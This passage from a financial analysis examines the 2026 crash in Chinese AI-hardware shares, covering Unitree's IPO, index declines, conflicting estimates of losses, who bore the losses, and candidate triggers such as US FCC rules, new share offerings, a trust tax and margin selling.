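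This supports one part of the popular argument, that it can be rational for investors to watch Beijing and neglect company accounts. But they won't necessarily pay too much, because the government in the model pushes prices down as readily as up. For a bubble, investors would have to expect the government to support falling prices more than it restrains rising ones. In slides from 2017, Brunnermeier and colleagues listed implicit guarantees to various sectors among the features of China's economy, but this was background, not a result of the model.

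The model also has only one asset. Pearson (2017), discussing *China's Model of Managing the Financial System*, pointed out that the model could apply equally well to mortgage-backed securities or Greek government bonds. It therefore can't explain why chip shares rose while consumer shares did not. To explain that difference, it's more useful to look at what buyers of a particular company's shares knew.

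### Unitree

Journalists who blame state backing mention Unitree more often than any other company. Caixin's *Chinese Robot Maker Unitree's IPO Prospectus Reveals Heavyweight Tech Backers* (2026) described its shareholders as technology heavyweights and state funds. The size of the state's stake depends on what counts as state-owned. In its draft prospectus, Unitree classed only 0.67% of its shares that way, but the Beijing robot industry fund held another 3.83% and had nominated a director. Adding the other funds run by state-linked managers, including CITIC, China Mobile and Shenzhen Capital, brings the total to about 15%, though some of these funds may also hold private money. Founder Wang Xingxing would control about 65% of the votes after the listing.

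The China Mobile fund invested in Unitree in June 2025 and paid the same price as Tencent and Alibaba, about 37 yuan a share after adjusting for new shares that Unitree later issued to existing holders. In August 2026 people were paying up to 1,100 yuan, about 30 times as much. State investors had judged Unitree a good buy at 37 yuan, but that isn't evidence that it was worth 1,100.

More state investors bought Unitree shares at the offer price of 150.80 yuan. The company's offering notice, printed in the securities newspaper 中国证券报 (2026), lists the national social security fund and the investment arms of China National Petroleum, China Southern Power Grid and China Telecom. Together they bought about 550 million yuan's worth, or 9% of the offering. DeepSeek bought 141 million yuan's worth and agreed not to sell for three years. State investors' purchases were tiny compared with the 23.16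 billion yuan of shares that changed hands on the first day of trading.

Unitree's share offering was famously reported as 8,000 times oversubscribed, but small investors paid nothing when they applied, according to the notice. They needed to hold shares worth at least 10,000 yuan, could order up to 6,000 Unitree shares, and paid only if they won some in a lottery. If the 8,000 refers to the 6.47 million shares first set aside for them, at least 8.6 million people applied, and they ordered about 7.8 trillion yuan of stock, far more than they could have paid for. Institutions ordered 2,761 times the shares first set aside for them, according to another page of the notice in 中国证券报.

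The pricing process gave everyone a reason to apply for shares. Unitree and its bank threw out the highest institutional bids, then set a price no higher than the average or median of the rest. Bidders who offered what the shares might fetch on the open market therefore risked being excluded. The remaining bids averaged about 152 yuan, and a few days later the shares opened at more than seven times that. Only about 30 million of the company's 404 million shares were available to trade.

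| Date | Unitree share price, in yuan |
| --- | --- |
| June 2025, private investment | about 37 |
| August 2026, offer price | 150.80 |
| 19 August, opening price | 1,100 |
| 19 August, close | about 845 |
| 20 August, close | 687 |
| 2 September, during trading | below 550 |
| 15 October, low | 404.03 |
| 29 October, midday | 666 |

Gasgoo's *Unitree Stock Price "Halves"* (2026) reported that Unitree's share price had halved from its peak by 2 September, the eleventh day of trading. The much-quoted 17% fall in profit cannot have caused this, because Unitree did not publish that figure until 28 October. By then the shares had rebounded, gaining more than 65% in seven trading days according to a 第一财经 headline of 26 October. Reuters wrote that day that the shares had halved since listing, but this was already out of date. Three days later the shares were 39% below the opening peak and 21%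 below the first day's close.

The profit figure is correct but covers only the third quarter. Yicai Global's *Unitree Drops as Profit Shrinks 17%, R&D Expenses Surge 250%* (2026) reported from the company's filing that quarterly net profit fell to 112.7 million yuan while revenue rose 70%. Research spending was three and a half times its level a year earlier, not double as D'Silva wrote. Over nine months, net profit rose 271%, partly because a large one-off charge for shares set aside for staff had reduced profit the year before, as 胡 (2026) explained in *增收不增利，宇树科技第三季度净利润环比下降49.55%*. Without one-off items, nine-month profit fell 19%.

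Investors had little excuse for being surprised. Unitree warned in its May draft prospectus that first-quarter profit excluding one-off items had fallen 52.55%, and that profit might drop further. Its first-half results, published around the time of the listing, showed a 19% fall on the same measure. Investors still paid 1,100 yuan a share, which valued the company at 445 billion yuan, about 750 times its 2025 profit excluding one-off items. Even after the first week's losses, it was valued at 877 times reported profit, compared with about 39 times for its industry, according to *Unitree sheds over 200b yuan in first trading week* (Ma, 2026).

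All this is consistent with buyers ignoring the accounts, but they may have had reasons other than state backing to buy. Unitree was already famous. 中国证券报 noted that its robots had danced and done martial arts in the 2025 and 2026 Spring Festival galas, and the company reported selling more humanoids in 2025 than any other. The galas are on state television, so the company's fame is hard to separate from official favour. Buyers also knew that Moore Threads and MetaX had soared on their first days of trading. Unitree's shares then lost half their value in two weeks while its backers stayed the same, which would be odd if state backing had been the main attraction.

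### Solar panels and electric cars

China has subsidised industries into overcapacity before. Its solar manufacturers got cheap land and loans, and guaranteed prices for solar power created demand for their panels. By 2024 Chinese factories could make more than 1,000 gigawatts of panels a year, but the world installed only about 600. Panel prices fell from nearly 2 yuan per watt in late 2022 to about 0.7 yuan in late 2024. Longi, one of the largest manufacturers, lost 8.6 billion yuan in 2024.

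Electric cars followed a similar path. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, estimated government support at $231 billion between 2009 and 2023. More than a hundred brands appeared, and a price war that began in 2023 spread through the industry. But China ended up with the world's largest solar and electric-car industries. A government that wants technology may see this as a success even if many shareholders lose money.

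The humanoid robot industry resembles these industries fairly closely. It has many makers with similar products, and local governments are eager to support them. Some robots' prices are already falling, 胡 reported, and Unitree's rival AgiBot shipped more humanoids in the first half of 2026. Robot makers are worse off than solar manufacturers were in that their product has fewer proven uses. Entertainment, research, education and data collection still accounted for more than 60% of humanoid shipments in that half-year, according to the research firm Counterpoint, cited by 第一财经. Manufacturing accounted for 13%.

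A new company can buy the equipment for a solar factory and be producing within a year or two. Making leading AI chips takes machines that export controls keep out of China and skills that few engineers have, so money alone can't quickly create a glut, though older types of chip are easier to overproduce. Innolight and Eoptolink, which make optical modules, sell largely to American data centres, so much of their demand never depended on Chinese subsidies. A US ban could hurt them more than a price war in China.

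Investors may have worried about a glut of advanced chips in 2026 even though there wasn't one. Solar shares peaked in 2021 and 2022, before panel prices collapsed.

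## How far did prices fall, and how much money was lost?

The STAR 50 fell 47% between 30 June and 26 November 2026, so the 40% fall that most newspapers reported in October was soon out of date. ChiNext fell by about half. The Shanghai Composite, which includes many banks and other companies with little connection to AI, fell 15%. Published estimates of the money lost range from $480 billion to $3.5 trillion, mainly because they count different shares over different periods. They all measure the fall in market value, which is a poor guide to what investors lost.

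### From the peak to 26 November

| Closing level in 2026 | STAR 50 | ChiNext | CSI 300 | Shanghai Composite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 22 June | – | – | about 5,058 | – |
| 30 June | 2,208 | 4,343 | – | 4,094 |
| 2 July | about 1,987 | about 4,017 | – | about 4,029 |
| 10 August | 1,738 | – | 4,702 | 3,967 |
| 17 August | 1,789 | – | 4,741 | 3,983 |
| 31 August | – | 3,439 | 4,625 | 3,986 |
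| 21 September | – | about 3,400 | about 4,540 | 3,950 |
| 28 September | – | 3,140 | 4,341 | 3,824 |
| 20 October | – | 2,739 | – | 3,735 |
| 22 October | – | – | 4,036 | – |
| Late October | about 1,325 | – | – | – |
| 19 November | 1,271 | 2,293 | – | 3,578 |
| 25 November | – | – | lowest since June 2025 | 3,476 |
| 26 November | about 1,170 | about 2,190 | – | about 3,477 |

The August and September levels come from weekly reviews in China Economic Review, those for 20 October from Xinhua's *Chinese shares close mixed Tuesday* (2026), and those for 19 November from 中金在线's *科创50指数收盘涨近2% 三市成交额1.31万亿* (2026). Levels marked "about" are calculated from percentage changes. For example, EconoTimes' *China Growth Shares Advance as Shanghai Composite Moves Above 3,600* (2026) put the STAR 50 at 1,221.79 at midday on 27 November, up 4.43%, so the previous day's close was about 1,170 (1,221.79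 ÷ 1.0443).

The indexes peaked on different days. The CSI 300 had its highest close on 22 June, and ChiNext set its record on 25 June. The STAR 50 closed at 1,989 on 24 June, according to 中金在线's *科创50指数涨近4%再创历史新高 半导体板块大涨* (2026). It then gained another 11% in four trading days and lost all of that gain in the next two. On 2 July alone it fell 7.7%, and several chip shares fell more than 11%, according to 第一财经's *收盘｜科创50指数跌7.7% 半导体、算力硬件产业链大幅回调* (2026).

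At first the falls were mostly in AI hardware shares. 金融界 reported that more than 4,300 mainland shares rose on 1 July, the day the STAR 50 began to fall. By the end of August, ChiNext was 21% below its 30 June level, but the Shanghai Composite had lost less than 3%.

The STAR 50 recovered 51 points in the week to 17 August, only about a tenth of what it had lost since June. Two days later, the STAR Market and ChiNext both slumped, and more than 100 shares fell by their daily limit, according to a headline listed in 第一财经's *今日股市1118丨科创50指数震荡攀升收涨2%* (2026).

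Shares in large companies outside the AI business were also falling by then. The CSI 300 fell for 12 weeks in a row up to 30 October, its longest run of weekly losses since 2005, according to *China Stock Market Crash Wipes Out ₹329 Lakh Crore* (Yadav, 2026). The run must have begun in mid-August, just as the STAR 50 was recovering.

The next sharp drop came on 28 September, when ChiNext lost 4.53% and the STAR 50 lost 4.06%, China Economic Review reported. Selling spread across the market after the National Day holiday in early October. On 15 October, 5,108 of the mainland's 5,565 listed shares fell, according to *A股跌破3700点 科技股腰斩、翻倍基金收益全部转负* (2026) in 财新网, Caixin's Chinese-language site. Caixin also counted 1,116 shares, one in five, that were cheaper than when the two-year rally began, at the opening on 24 September 2024, the day of the stimulus announcement.

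Daily turnover fell from 3.66 trillion yuan on 1 July to 1.38 trillion on 18 November, the lowest of the year up to then. On 25 November, more than 4,900 shares fell, the Shanghai Composite closed below 3,500, and ChiNext closed more than 50% below its record, according to 中金在线's *A股收评：创业板指跌4.19%较年内高点回撤超50%* (2026). The next day, the Shenzhen Component, an index of 500 Shenzhen shares, dropped below 10,000 during trading, nearly 39% below its June high, according to 中金在线's *快讯：三大指数集体再创年内新低 深成指跌破1万点* (2026).

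The STAR 50 closed at about 1,170 that day. This was probably its low, since the index rose 15% on 27 November, according to 中金在线's *科创50，今日涨幅居历史第三* (2026). At 1,170, the index had lost all its 2026 gains and was 12% lower than when Reuters said the bubble had burst, but it was still about 80% above its level before the 2024 stimulus.

Confusing the STAR 50 with the STAR Composite can easily lead to wrong percentages. On 29 June the STAR 50 closed at 2,126 and the STAR Composite at 2,416.67, according to 华尔街见闻's *创历史新高！科创板成交额突破6000亿元*. The STAR Composite was at 1,603.89 on 20 October, about a third lower. Comparing its June level with the STAR 50's November low would give a fall of 52%, although neither index had fallen by that amount.

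### Why the loss estimates differ

The $480 billion figure comes from the Reuters analysis. It presumably covers the 50 companies in the STAR 50, from their peak to late October, because Reuters gave it in the same sentence as the index's 40% fall. If those companies were worth $1.2 trillion at the peak, a 47% fall would bring the loss to about $560 billion by 26 November. Tiarsmith (2026), in *Investors Who Piled Into China's AI Boom Just Watched About $480 Billion*, pointed out that the Reuters figure was a paper decline.

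The $2.4 trillion loss that ChinaTechNews repeated without citing a source is a Bloomberg estimate, according to EconoTimes' *Bloomberg Estimates $2.4 Trillion Loss in China’s Mainland Share-Market Value* (2026). It is five times the Reuters figure because it covers all mainland shares and starts from a high in May, but most of the companies it includes don't make AI hardware.

Bloomberg's estimate of a $2.4 trillion loss is plausible because it is consistent with the fall in share indexes. At October's exchange rate of about 6.7 yuan to the dollar, the loss is 16 trillion yuan. Margin-debt figures for the end of June imply that tradable mainland shares alone were worth about 105 trillion yuan, so the loss was at most about 15% of the market. By 22 October, the CSI 300 had fallen 20% from its high, and the Shanghai Composite had fallen about 9% since June.

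New listings add to a market's total value, which can hide losses in other shares. The memory-chip maker CXMT listed in the second half of 2026, and on 15 October its market value fell below 3 trillion yuan, or about $450 billion. If Bloomberg simply subtracted the October total from the May total, its figure would understate the losses in other shares by nearly that amount.

A third estimate, the $1.7 trillion that Faisal cited from Bloomberg data, leaves out most mainland companies but includes Hong Kong's internet giants.

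| Market value loss | Shares covered | Period | First source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $480 billion | Apparently the STAR 50 companies | Peak to late October | Reuters |
| $1.7 trillion | STAR 50, ChiNext and Hang Seng Tech | End of June to late November | Bloomberg |
| $2.4 trillion | All mainland shares | May high to about 22 October | Bloomberg |

These losses overlap, since the STAR 50's companies are in all three, so adding them together would count the same shares several times.

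Two other widely quoted figures have no traceable source. One is $1.75 trillion "since June", which ChinaTechNews' *What’s going on in China?* (2026) took from the financial site Finbold on 22 October. It can't be the $1.7 trillion in the table, because that figure runs to late November. Finbold gave the $1.75 trillion right after the CSI 300's 20% fall, but did not say that it describes that index. If it does, the 300 companies would have been worth about 58 trillion yuan in June, which is possible.

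The other figure, $3.5 trillion, comes from Wong's *China's Stocks Plunge as $3.5 Trillion Wipeout Deepens* (2026), published on a Thai news site on 27 October. Three days later, Yadav reported a loss of 329 lakh crore (329 trillion) rupees to Indian readers. At 94 rupees to the dollar, that is $3.5 trillion, so it looks like the same estimate in another currency. This is $1.1 trillion more than Bloomberg's estimate, although the two appeared only days apart and prices didn't fall nearly enough in those days to explain the gap. The CSI 300 even rose 1.7% on 23 October, according to EconoTimes' *China’s Stock Slide Puts Earnings Forecasts Under Pressure* (2026). The $3.5 trillion may include Hong Kong, or it may be wrong. Without an original source for either figure, there is no good reason to use them.

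### Who lost money

Suppose a company has 1,000 shares. The founder owns 900 that cost 1 yuan each, and an early investor owns 100 that cost 10 yuan each. At the end of June the early investor sells all 100 to a new buyer at 100 yuan each, which values the company at 100,000 yuan. By late November the price has fallen to 53 yuan, the same 47% drop as the STAR 50.

The company's market value has fallen by 47,000 yuan. The new buyer paid 10,000 yuan for shares now worth 5,300 and has lost 4,700, a tenth of that fall. The early investor keeps a profit of 9,000 yuan. The founder's shares are worth 42,300 yuan less than in June, but still 46,800 more than they cost. The buyer's money went to the early investor in June, when prices were still rising, so it did not disappear in the crash.

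The founder's loss still matters, because shares that have halved in price are worth less as collateral for a loan, and the company would have to sell twice as many new ones to raise the same sum. But it differs from the buyer's loss, and the $480 billion includes both in unknown proportions. The billions in losses that Schwartz described in The Week come from the same Reuters figure, so they too are mainly losses of market value.

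For an investor in the STAR 50, nearly everything depended on the date of purchase:

| Bought the STAR 50 at | Gain or loss by 26 November 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| September 2024, before the stimulus | about +80% |
| End of 2024 | about +18% |
| End of 2025 | −13% |
| End of March 2026 | about −7% |
| 25 May 2026 | about −38% |
| 30 June 2026 | −47% |
| 17 August 2026 | −35% |
| Late October 2026 | about −12% |

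These figures ignore dividends and fees. The people who lost most had bought between late May and August, and trading was heavy around then. On 29 June, the day before the peak, trading on the STAR Market reached a record 606 billion yuan, 华尔街见闻 reported, nearly 5% of the board's total value. Some of those buyers sold again within hours or days, so the turnover doesn't show how many people still held shares when prices fell. But everyone who sold to them that day got close to the highest price ever.

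Investors who borrowed to buy shares lost more than the table suggests. An investor who put in 100,000 yuan at the peak and borrowed another 100,000 would have had shares worth 106,000 yuan on 26 November. Repaying the loan would leave 6,000 yuan, a loss of 94% before interest. Many such investors would have sold before then. Selling after a 30% fall, when the shares were worth 140% of the loan, a level that worries brokers, would have left 40,000 yuan, but the investor would have missed any later rebound.

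Investors in a single company could also lose more than the index did. By the time Reuters published its analysis, MetaX and Moore Threads shares had halved since July, and CXMT had lost more than a quarter of its value in a month. 财新网 reported that CXMT closed at 43.59 yuan on 15 October, below its first-day opening price. The shares had never been so cheap except on that first day, when they touched 38.11 yuan. Everyone who had bought CXMT on the open market after that day and still held it was therefore losing money, less than four months after it listed.

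The winners were people who sold before the fall, including those who got Moore Threads or MetaX shares at the offer price and sold them in the first half of 2026. Most of the companies' founders and early backers could not sell then, because Chinese law bars people who owned shares before an offering from selling them for a year after the listing. Moore Threads' early shareholders had to wait until December 2026, so they missed the peak, though many will still have a large profit.

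Companies that sold new shares gained too. The AI chipmaker Enflame raised about $908 million in a heavily oversubscribed offering around the start of September, according to China Economic Review. The STAR 50 had already been falling for two months by then.

### Funds, households and foreign investors

Many households own technology shares through funds. 财新网 reported in a headline on 15 October that technology shares had halved and that funds which had doubled investors' money were now all showing losses. The article did not list the funds or give their starting dates, but the claim is consistent with the size of the fall. A 50% fall returns a fund that has doubled to its starting value, and a 39% fall would erase the 64% gain that a STAR 50 fund made in the first half of the year.

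Investors can lose a lot of money in a fund whose price ends where it started. Suppose a fund holds 100 million yuan in January and doubles to 200 million by June. The gain attracts new investors, who put in 900 million, and then the share price halves. The fund now holds 550 million yuan, so investors have lost 450 million of the 1 billion they put in, even though the fund's return since January is zero. Fund returns therefore understate households' losses if, as usually happens, more money came in after prices had risen.

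None of the loss estimates separates households from companies, funds and the state, so households' total losses are unknown. The direct evidence is anecdotal, such as what Chen Wensheng and his friends told Reuters about their losses. Reuters also reported that many investors were moving into safer assets out of frustration with an investment theme Beijing had backed.

Foreign investors also sold, but not in a rush. They reportedly withdrew about 90 billion yuan in the third quarter, roughly 2% of the more than 4 trillion yuan of A-shares they held at the record. HSBC research cited by Reuters in late October found that Asia funds had been selling Chinese shares for three months. Chinese shares still made up more of these funds' portfolios than of their benchmark indexes.

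## What set off the selling?

Nobody has found a single event that started the crash. The traders Reuters interviewed blamed high prices, tax bills and the threat that America or other countries would ban Chinese equipment from data centres, but Reuters saw no obvious trigger. Most of the news that people later blamed came out weeks or months after the STAR 50 peaked on 30 June. Some of it does explain why particular shares fell on particular days, and borrowed money probably deepened the overall fall.

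A proposed cause can explain the fall only if it came first, and the shares most exposed to that cause should have fallen more than others.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 25 June | Margin debt peaks |
| 30 June | The STAR 50 peaks |
| About 1 July | America's communications regulator plans to extend its security blacklist to components |
| 17 July | Shares fall on worries about CXMT's $8.6 billion offering |
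| Late July | Beijing sets a deadline for a 20% tax on offshore trust income |
| Early August | Reports of a US ban on new Chinese data-centre parts |
| 24 August | Shares fall on worries about fundraising by Yangtze Memory and Alibaba |
| Late September | A US Senate bill on optical modules, and a summit between Trump and Xi |
| 1 October | Morgan Stanley describes a possible American rule on optical modules |
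| 16 October | China proposes controls on exports of its own AI technology |

By 10 August the STAR 50 had fallen 21% from its peak, which was nearly half of the points it would lose by 26 November. Nothing in the lower part of the table can explain this early fall.

### The first two days

The STAR 50 lost 10% over 1 and 2 July. The only news in the table close to those dates is from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which approves electronic equipment for sale in America. The FCC keeps a "Covered List" of equipment it considers a security risk, and Law360's *FCC Wants To Extend Covered List's Reach To Components* reported that the agency planned to ban the parts inside such equipment too. The FCC announced the plan on a Wednesday, apparently 1 July, after Chinese markets had closed, so it could have contributed to the 7.7% fall on 2 July but not to the fall the day before. ChiNext,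 where the big exporters of optical modules trade, also lost less over the two days (7.5%) than the STAR 50, whose chip designers sell mainly in China.

Another possibility is that the buying ran out. Margin debt peaked at 3.03 trillion yuan on 25 June, three trading days before the STAR 50 did, and stayed above 3 trillion for only nine trading days, according to Huang (2026), *两融余额回撤6200亿，杠杆资金结构性换仓*. An index that has climbed on borrowed money can fall without any bad news once people stop borrowing more. The timing fits this explanation, but a three-day gap could easily be chance.

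Share prices had been high for months before the fall, so high prices can't explain why it started on 1 July. They better explain which shares fell most, since AI hardware lost far more than the broad market. The pattern is less consistent among AI shares. By late October, Innolight and Eoptolink, both profitable, had fallen further than MetaX and Moore Threads, which were still losing money when they listed.

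### New shares

On 17 July the Shanghai Composite fell 3.05%. InfoQuest's *ภาวะตลาดหุ้นจีน* (2026), a Thai market report, attributed the fall to fear that offerings by CXMT, and later by Unitree and the chipmaker Yangtze Memory, would draw money out of AI shares that were already too expensive.

An offering takes cash out of the stock market once, when buyers pay the company. Later trades only move money from buyers to sellers. CXMT expected to raise more than 66 billion yuan, according to Xinhua's *China's memory chipmaker CXMT surges 531 pct in record-breaking debut* (2026). That exceeds the $8.6 billion figure, probably because it includes extra shares that the underwriters could sell. The sum was a record for the STAR Market but less than 0.1% of the value of all tradable mainland shares.

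Those later trades can still push other shares down. A fund manager who has 1 billion yuan in chip shares and no spare cash, and who wants 5% of the fund in CXMT, has to sell 50 million yuan of other shares. The manager then uses the money to buy CXMT shares from someone who got them in the offering. If that person buys other chip shares with it, chip share prices may hardly move, but if the money goes into a bank account or a bank's shares, chip shares fall. The amounts could be large, since the shares that CXMT sold for 66 billion yuan were worth about 370 billion at the end of the first day. Other investors who expect this may sell before the new shares start trading.

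CXMT was also an attractive alternative to the chip shares people already owned. *CXMT debuts with record A-share IPO* (Ma and Tao, 2026) reported that its shares closed 466% above their offer price on 27 July, valuing the company at 3.28 trillion yuan. CXMT had forecast a first-half profit of 50 to 57 billion yuan, so even after the jump its shares traded at only about 30 times annualized profit, a far lower multiple than the STAR 50's.

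The evidence that the offering hurt other shares is weak, though. InfoQuest named four big losers on 17 July: Cambricon, the chip manufacturer SMIC, Innolight and Eoptolink. All fell between 6.9% and 7.9%, but Innolight and Eoptolink make optical modules and have less in common with CXMT, which makes memory chips. Japan's Nikkei index fell 4% the same day, more than Shanghai, and CXMT's offering is unlikely to have caused that. If the offering was drawing money out of other shares, the market should have fallen further when CXMT began trading. Instead, the Shanghai Composite rose about 5% between 17 July and 10 August. CXMT's own jump did not contribute to that rise, because the index excludes even the largest newly listed companies for their first three months.

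Worries about new shares returned on 24 August, when technology shares fell on the fundraising plans of Yangtze Memory and Alibaba, according to Business Standard's *China stocks fall as tech shares come under pressure* (2026). The Shanghai Composite lost 0.59% that day and the Shenzhen Component 2.13%. Alibaba's shares don't trade on the mainland, so its fundraising would have drawn mostly on other investors' money.

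CXMT itself held up until the autumn, then fell along with nearly everything else.

### The American ban that had not happened

Reuters attributed the 60% fall in Innolight and Eoptolink shares partly to the US government's moves towards banning them from supplying American data centres. AI data centres need huge numbers of optical modules, which American regulators call optical transceivers, and Chinese companies make about two-thirds of the world's supply.

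In early August investors learned that the FCC was drafting a ban on new Chinese optical modules (Stanciuc 2026, *FCC optics ban would hit US hyperscalers, Counterpoint says*). Chinese optical suppliers lost $19.1 billion of market value (Li 2026, *Chinese optical suppliers confront FCC threat after US$19.1B sell-off*). But in mid-September the FCC finished a stricter rule on approving equipment and left optical modules out of it (Kwon 2026, *중국산 광트랜시버, 美 규제서 제외…AI 데이터센터 업계 '안도'*; Lee and Cheng 2026, *China optical transceivers avoid US FCC curbs*).

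The relief lasted less than two weeks. On 25 September four senators from both parties introduced a bill, S.5548, that names Innolight and Eoptolink. It would stop the federal government from buying their modules for national security systems, which are used for defence, intelligence and other classified work. Huxiu's *1700亿市值蒸发* (2026) pointed out that the bill exempts commercial data centres, which buy most of the modules, and allows a five-year transition. Innolight, Eoptolink and a third supplier, TFC, still lost more than 170 billion yuan of market value on 28 September, the next trading day.

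The best evidence that investors cared about American rules comes from 8 October, the first trading day after the National Day holiday. A week earlier, Morgan Stanley had described a rule the FCC might adopt for the next generation of modules. Chinese modules would still be allowed if American companies supplied at least 65% of the value of their parts. Electrical chips make up 35% to 42% of that value and optical chips another 25% to 32%, according to 上海证券报's *海外政策猜想引发大跌 多家光通信公司回应* (2026). To reach 65%, a module maker would have to buy nearly all its chips from American companies. The rule would therefore hurt Chinese chip suppliers much more than the companies that assemble the modules.

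| Company | Product | Fall on 8 October |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yuanjie | Optical chips | 20%, the daily limit |
| Everbright Photonics | Optical chips | 20%, the daily limit |
| Youxun | Electrical chips | 10.65% |
| Innolight | Finished modules | 3.15% |
| Eoptolink | Finished modules | 2.7% |

The shares fell in almost exactly the order expected under the rule, which would be unlikely in a general panic. But no such rule existed, and Morgan Stanley's note was based on conversations in Washington. Everbright told 每日经济新闻 that sales of the modules would not rise sharply until 2028 or 2029.

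The same figures suggest that the ban explains only part of the 60%. Innolight fell a little more than 8% on 28 September and about 3% on 8 October, a combined loss of about 11%. It had lost nearly 8% on 17 July, with no news of a ban. Investors may also have gradually come to expect a ban on days with no headlines, but that is hard to test.

By early November there was still no ban on Chinese modules in commercial data centres. On 29 October the FCC voted to bar Chinese laboratories from testing equipment for the American market (Neenan, 2026, *FCC Votes to Block Chinese Labs from Testing U.S. Equipment*), but that vote did not restrict who makes the equipment. Zhou (2026), in *Small Agency, Big Reach*, writes that the FCC usually restricts a whole category of foreign products and then exempts some companies. Zhou also lists optical modules among the goods for which America still depends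 on China, which would make a sudden and complete ban expensive.

### Taxes and China's own export controls

The traders Reuters cited almost certainly meant bills from the new tax on offshore trusts, though Reuters did not specify. Many founders of Chinese companies keep their shares in these legal arrangements. In late July Beijing imposed a 20% tax on income from the trusts and gave people until 22 October to declare it. AsiaOne's *China's super-rich scramble to exit offshore trusts, raise cash as taxman knocks* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a technology billionaire's family office that was selling about half the shares it held. Some people could not use their recent losses on shares to reduce the bill.

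The tax is a poor explanation for the crash because it arrived after the peak and fell hardest on founders of firms listed in Hong Kong and New York. When a co-founder of the restaurant chain Haidilao sold $350 million of stock, its Hong Kong shares fell 13%, and investors began to worry about other founder-controlled companies such as Xiaomi and the sportswear maker Li Ning, according to China Money Network's *China’s Tax Changes Spark Concerns of Founder Share Sales* (2026). If the tax had driven the crash, Hong Kong should have fallen further than the mainland. But in the week to 28 September, less than a month before the deadline, the Hang Seng Index lost 1.6% and the mainland's ChiNext lost 7.6%.

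Reuters also mentioned "curbs on Chinese exports", and The Straits Times linked those words to an article about China's own plans. On 16 October the government proposed controls on 23 AI technologies. AI models with at least 2 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, could need permission for export, according to Chan's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026). Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max are that large. The draft excludes access through an API, which lets customers use a model online while it stays on the developer's computers, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

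The proposal was announced on 16 October, too late to have set off the selling. More than 5,000 mainland shares had fallen the day before. The proposal's clearest targets are AI labs, none of which were in the STAR 50, though it also covers some chip-design technology.

### Too much bad news on 28 September

Markets were closed for the Mid-Autumn Festival from 25 to 27 September, so several days' news reached investors at once. The summit between Trump and Xi had brought limited relief on tariffs but no breakthrough on technology, and bond yields were rising around the world. 格隆汇's *集体崩盘，光通信怎么了？* (2026) listed three other causes. The first two were the Senate bill and a plan by the optical fibre maker Hengtong to raise up to 6.6 billion yuan by issuing shares, which could dilute existing owners by nearly 30%. The third was a warning from the American software company Oracle that a data centre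 might open late because regulators had rejected a gas pipeline for its power supply.

The dates don't show which explanation is right, but the price moves help a little. Hengtong and several other fibre makers fell by their daily limit of 10%, while Innolight, which the Senate bill named, fell more than 8%, though its limit is 20%. 格隆汇's *光通信罕见集体下跌，到底怎么看？* (2026) explains that part of Hengtong's money was for new fibre production, which reminded investors of earlier gluts. China Economic Review reported that the Hang Seng Index rose 0.54% that day. This makes disappointment over the summit a less likely cause, because it should have hurt Chinese companies in Hong Kong too.

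Rising bond yields hurt expensive shares most because their price depends on profits far in the future. At an interest rate of 3%, a profit of 100 yuan in ten years is worth about 74 yuan today. At 4% it is worth about 68 yuan, or 9% less. A profit due in two years loses only 2% of its value. Higher yields should have hurt American technology shares too, but the Nasdaq set a record about a week later.

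Doubts about AI demand are a more promising explanation. Reuters cited them in the first sentence of its report, and AI shares in Japan and South Korea also fell on several bad days. On 22 October, South Korea's main index lost more than 3.5% and ChiNext about 2.5% as investors questioned whether spending on AI would pay off soon enough, according to International Business Times' *Shanghai Stocks Slide Toward Yearly Lows as China Tech Sell-Off Deepens* (2026). But American companies do much of that spending, and their shares had hardly fallen when the STAR 50 was down 40%. Worries about demand may have pushed Chinese shares down on some days, but they don't explain why those shares fell so much further than others.

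Other news mainly affected stocks outside AI. The same article cited as causes fading hopes of government stimulus and weaker profit growth at the battery maker CATL, which has a heavy weight in the CSI 300.

### How borrowing deepens a fall

Many brokers ask an investor for more money when the assets in a margin account are worth less than 140% of the debt, and sell the investor's shares if this ratio falls to 130%.

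Suppose an investor puts up 100,000 yuan, borrows another 100,000 and buys 200,000 yuan of shares. The ratio of shares to debt is 200%. If the shares fall 35%, they are worth 130,000 yuan and the ratio drops to 130%. If the investor has no more cash, the investor or the broker has to sell 25,000 yuan of shares and repay debt with the money to get the ratio back to 140%. That leaves 105,000 yuan of shares against a debt of 75,000.

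The next forced sale comes much sooner. If prices drop another 7%, the shares are worth 97,500 yuan, the ratio is back at 130%, and the broker must sell another 18,750 yuan of shares. From then on, every further fall of 7% forces the sale of about 19% of the remaining shares. If many accounts hold the same companies, each sale pushes prices down and brings other accounts closer to their limits. Shares in good companies fall too, because when a share has fallen by its daily limit and nobody will buy it, the broker has to sell something else in the account.

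Short sellers can slow such a fall because they buy shares when they close their positions to take profits, but China still had very few of them. 财新网 warned on 16 October that this imbalance could make both rises and falls steeper.

| Date in 2026 | Margin balance, in trillion yuan |
| --- | --- |
| 25 June | 3.03 |
| 23 September | 2.66 |
| 30 September | about 2.57 |
| 19 October | 2.48 |
| 27 October | 2.41 |

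The margin loan balance fell most in July, by more than 400 billion yuan. It changed little in August and most of September, then fell on 13 trading days in a row in October. Borrowing was evidently still weak in November, since the exchanges announced on the 22nd that they would cut the margin requirement from 100% to 80% (Global Times, *China cuts margin requirements for A shares*, 2026).

Investors sold most heavily the shares they had bought most with borrowed money. In the first half of the year, net margin buying of Innolight came to 22.7 billion yuan, more than for any other company. From July to 27 October, net margin selling of it came to 22.8 billion yuan, also the most for any company. Shares in the ten companies with the most margin selling all fell by more than 40%. Innolight's fall is therefore a poor test of the American ban's effect, because its shares were also the most exposed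 to borrowing.

These figures don't show how much of the selling was forced, because margin debt falls whether an investor chooses to sell and repay a loan or a broker sells the shares to recover it. An analyst quoted by 第一财经 said that the cash in margin accounts rose in July while the debt fell. That suggests many investors were selling by choice and waiting to buy again.

The October fall looks more like forced selling. Analysts at CITIC Securities compared the 100 shares most popular with institutions and the 100 with the most margin debt. Up to 9 October the institutions' favourites had clearly fallen further, but by 15 October the heavily margined shares had fallen further. Institutions seem to have started this second wave of selling, and borrowers seem to have made it worse. On 15 October alone, investors repaid 31 billion yuan more in margin loans than they took out.

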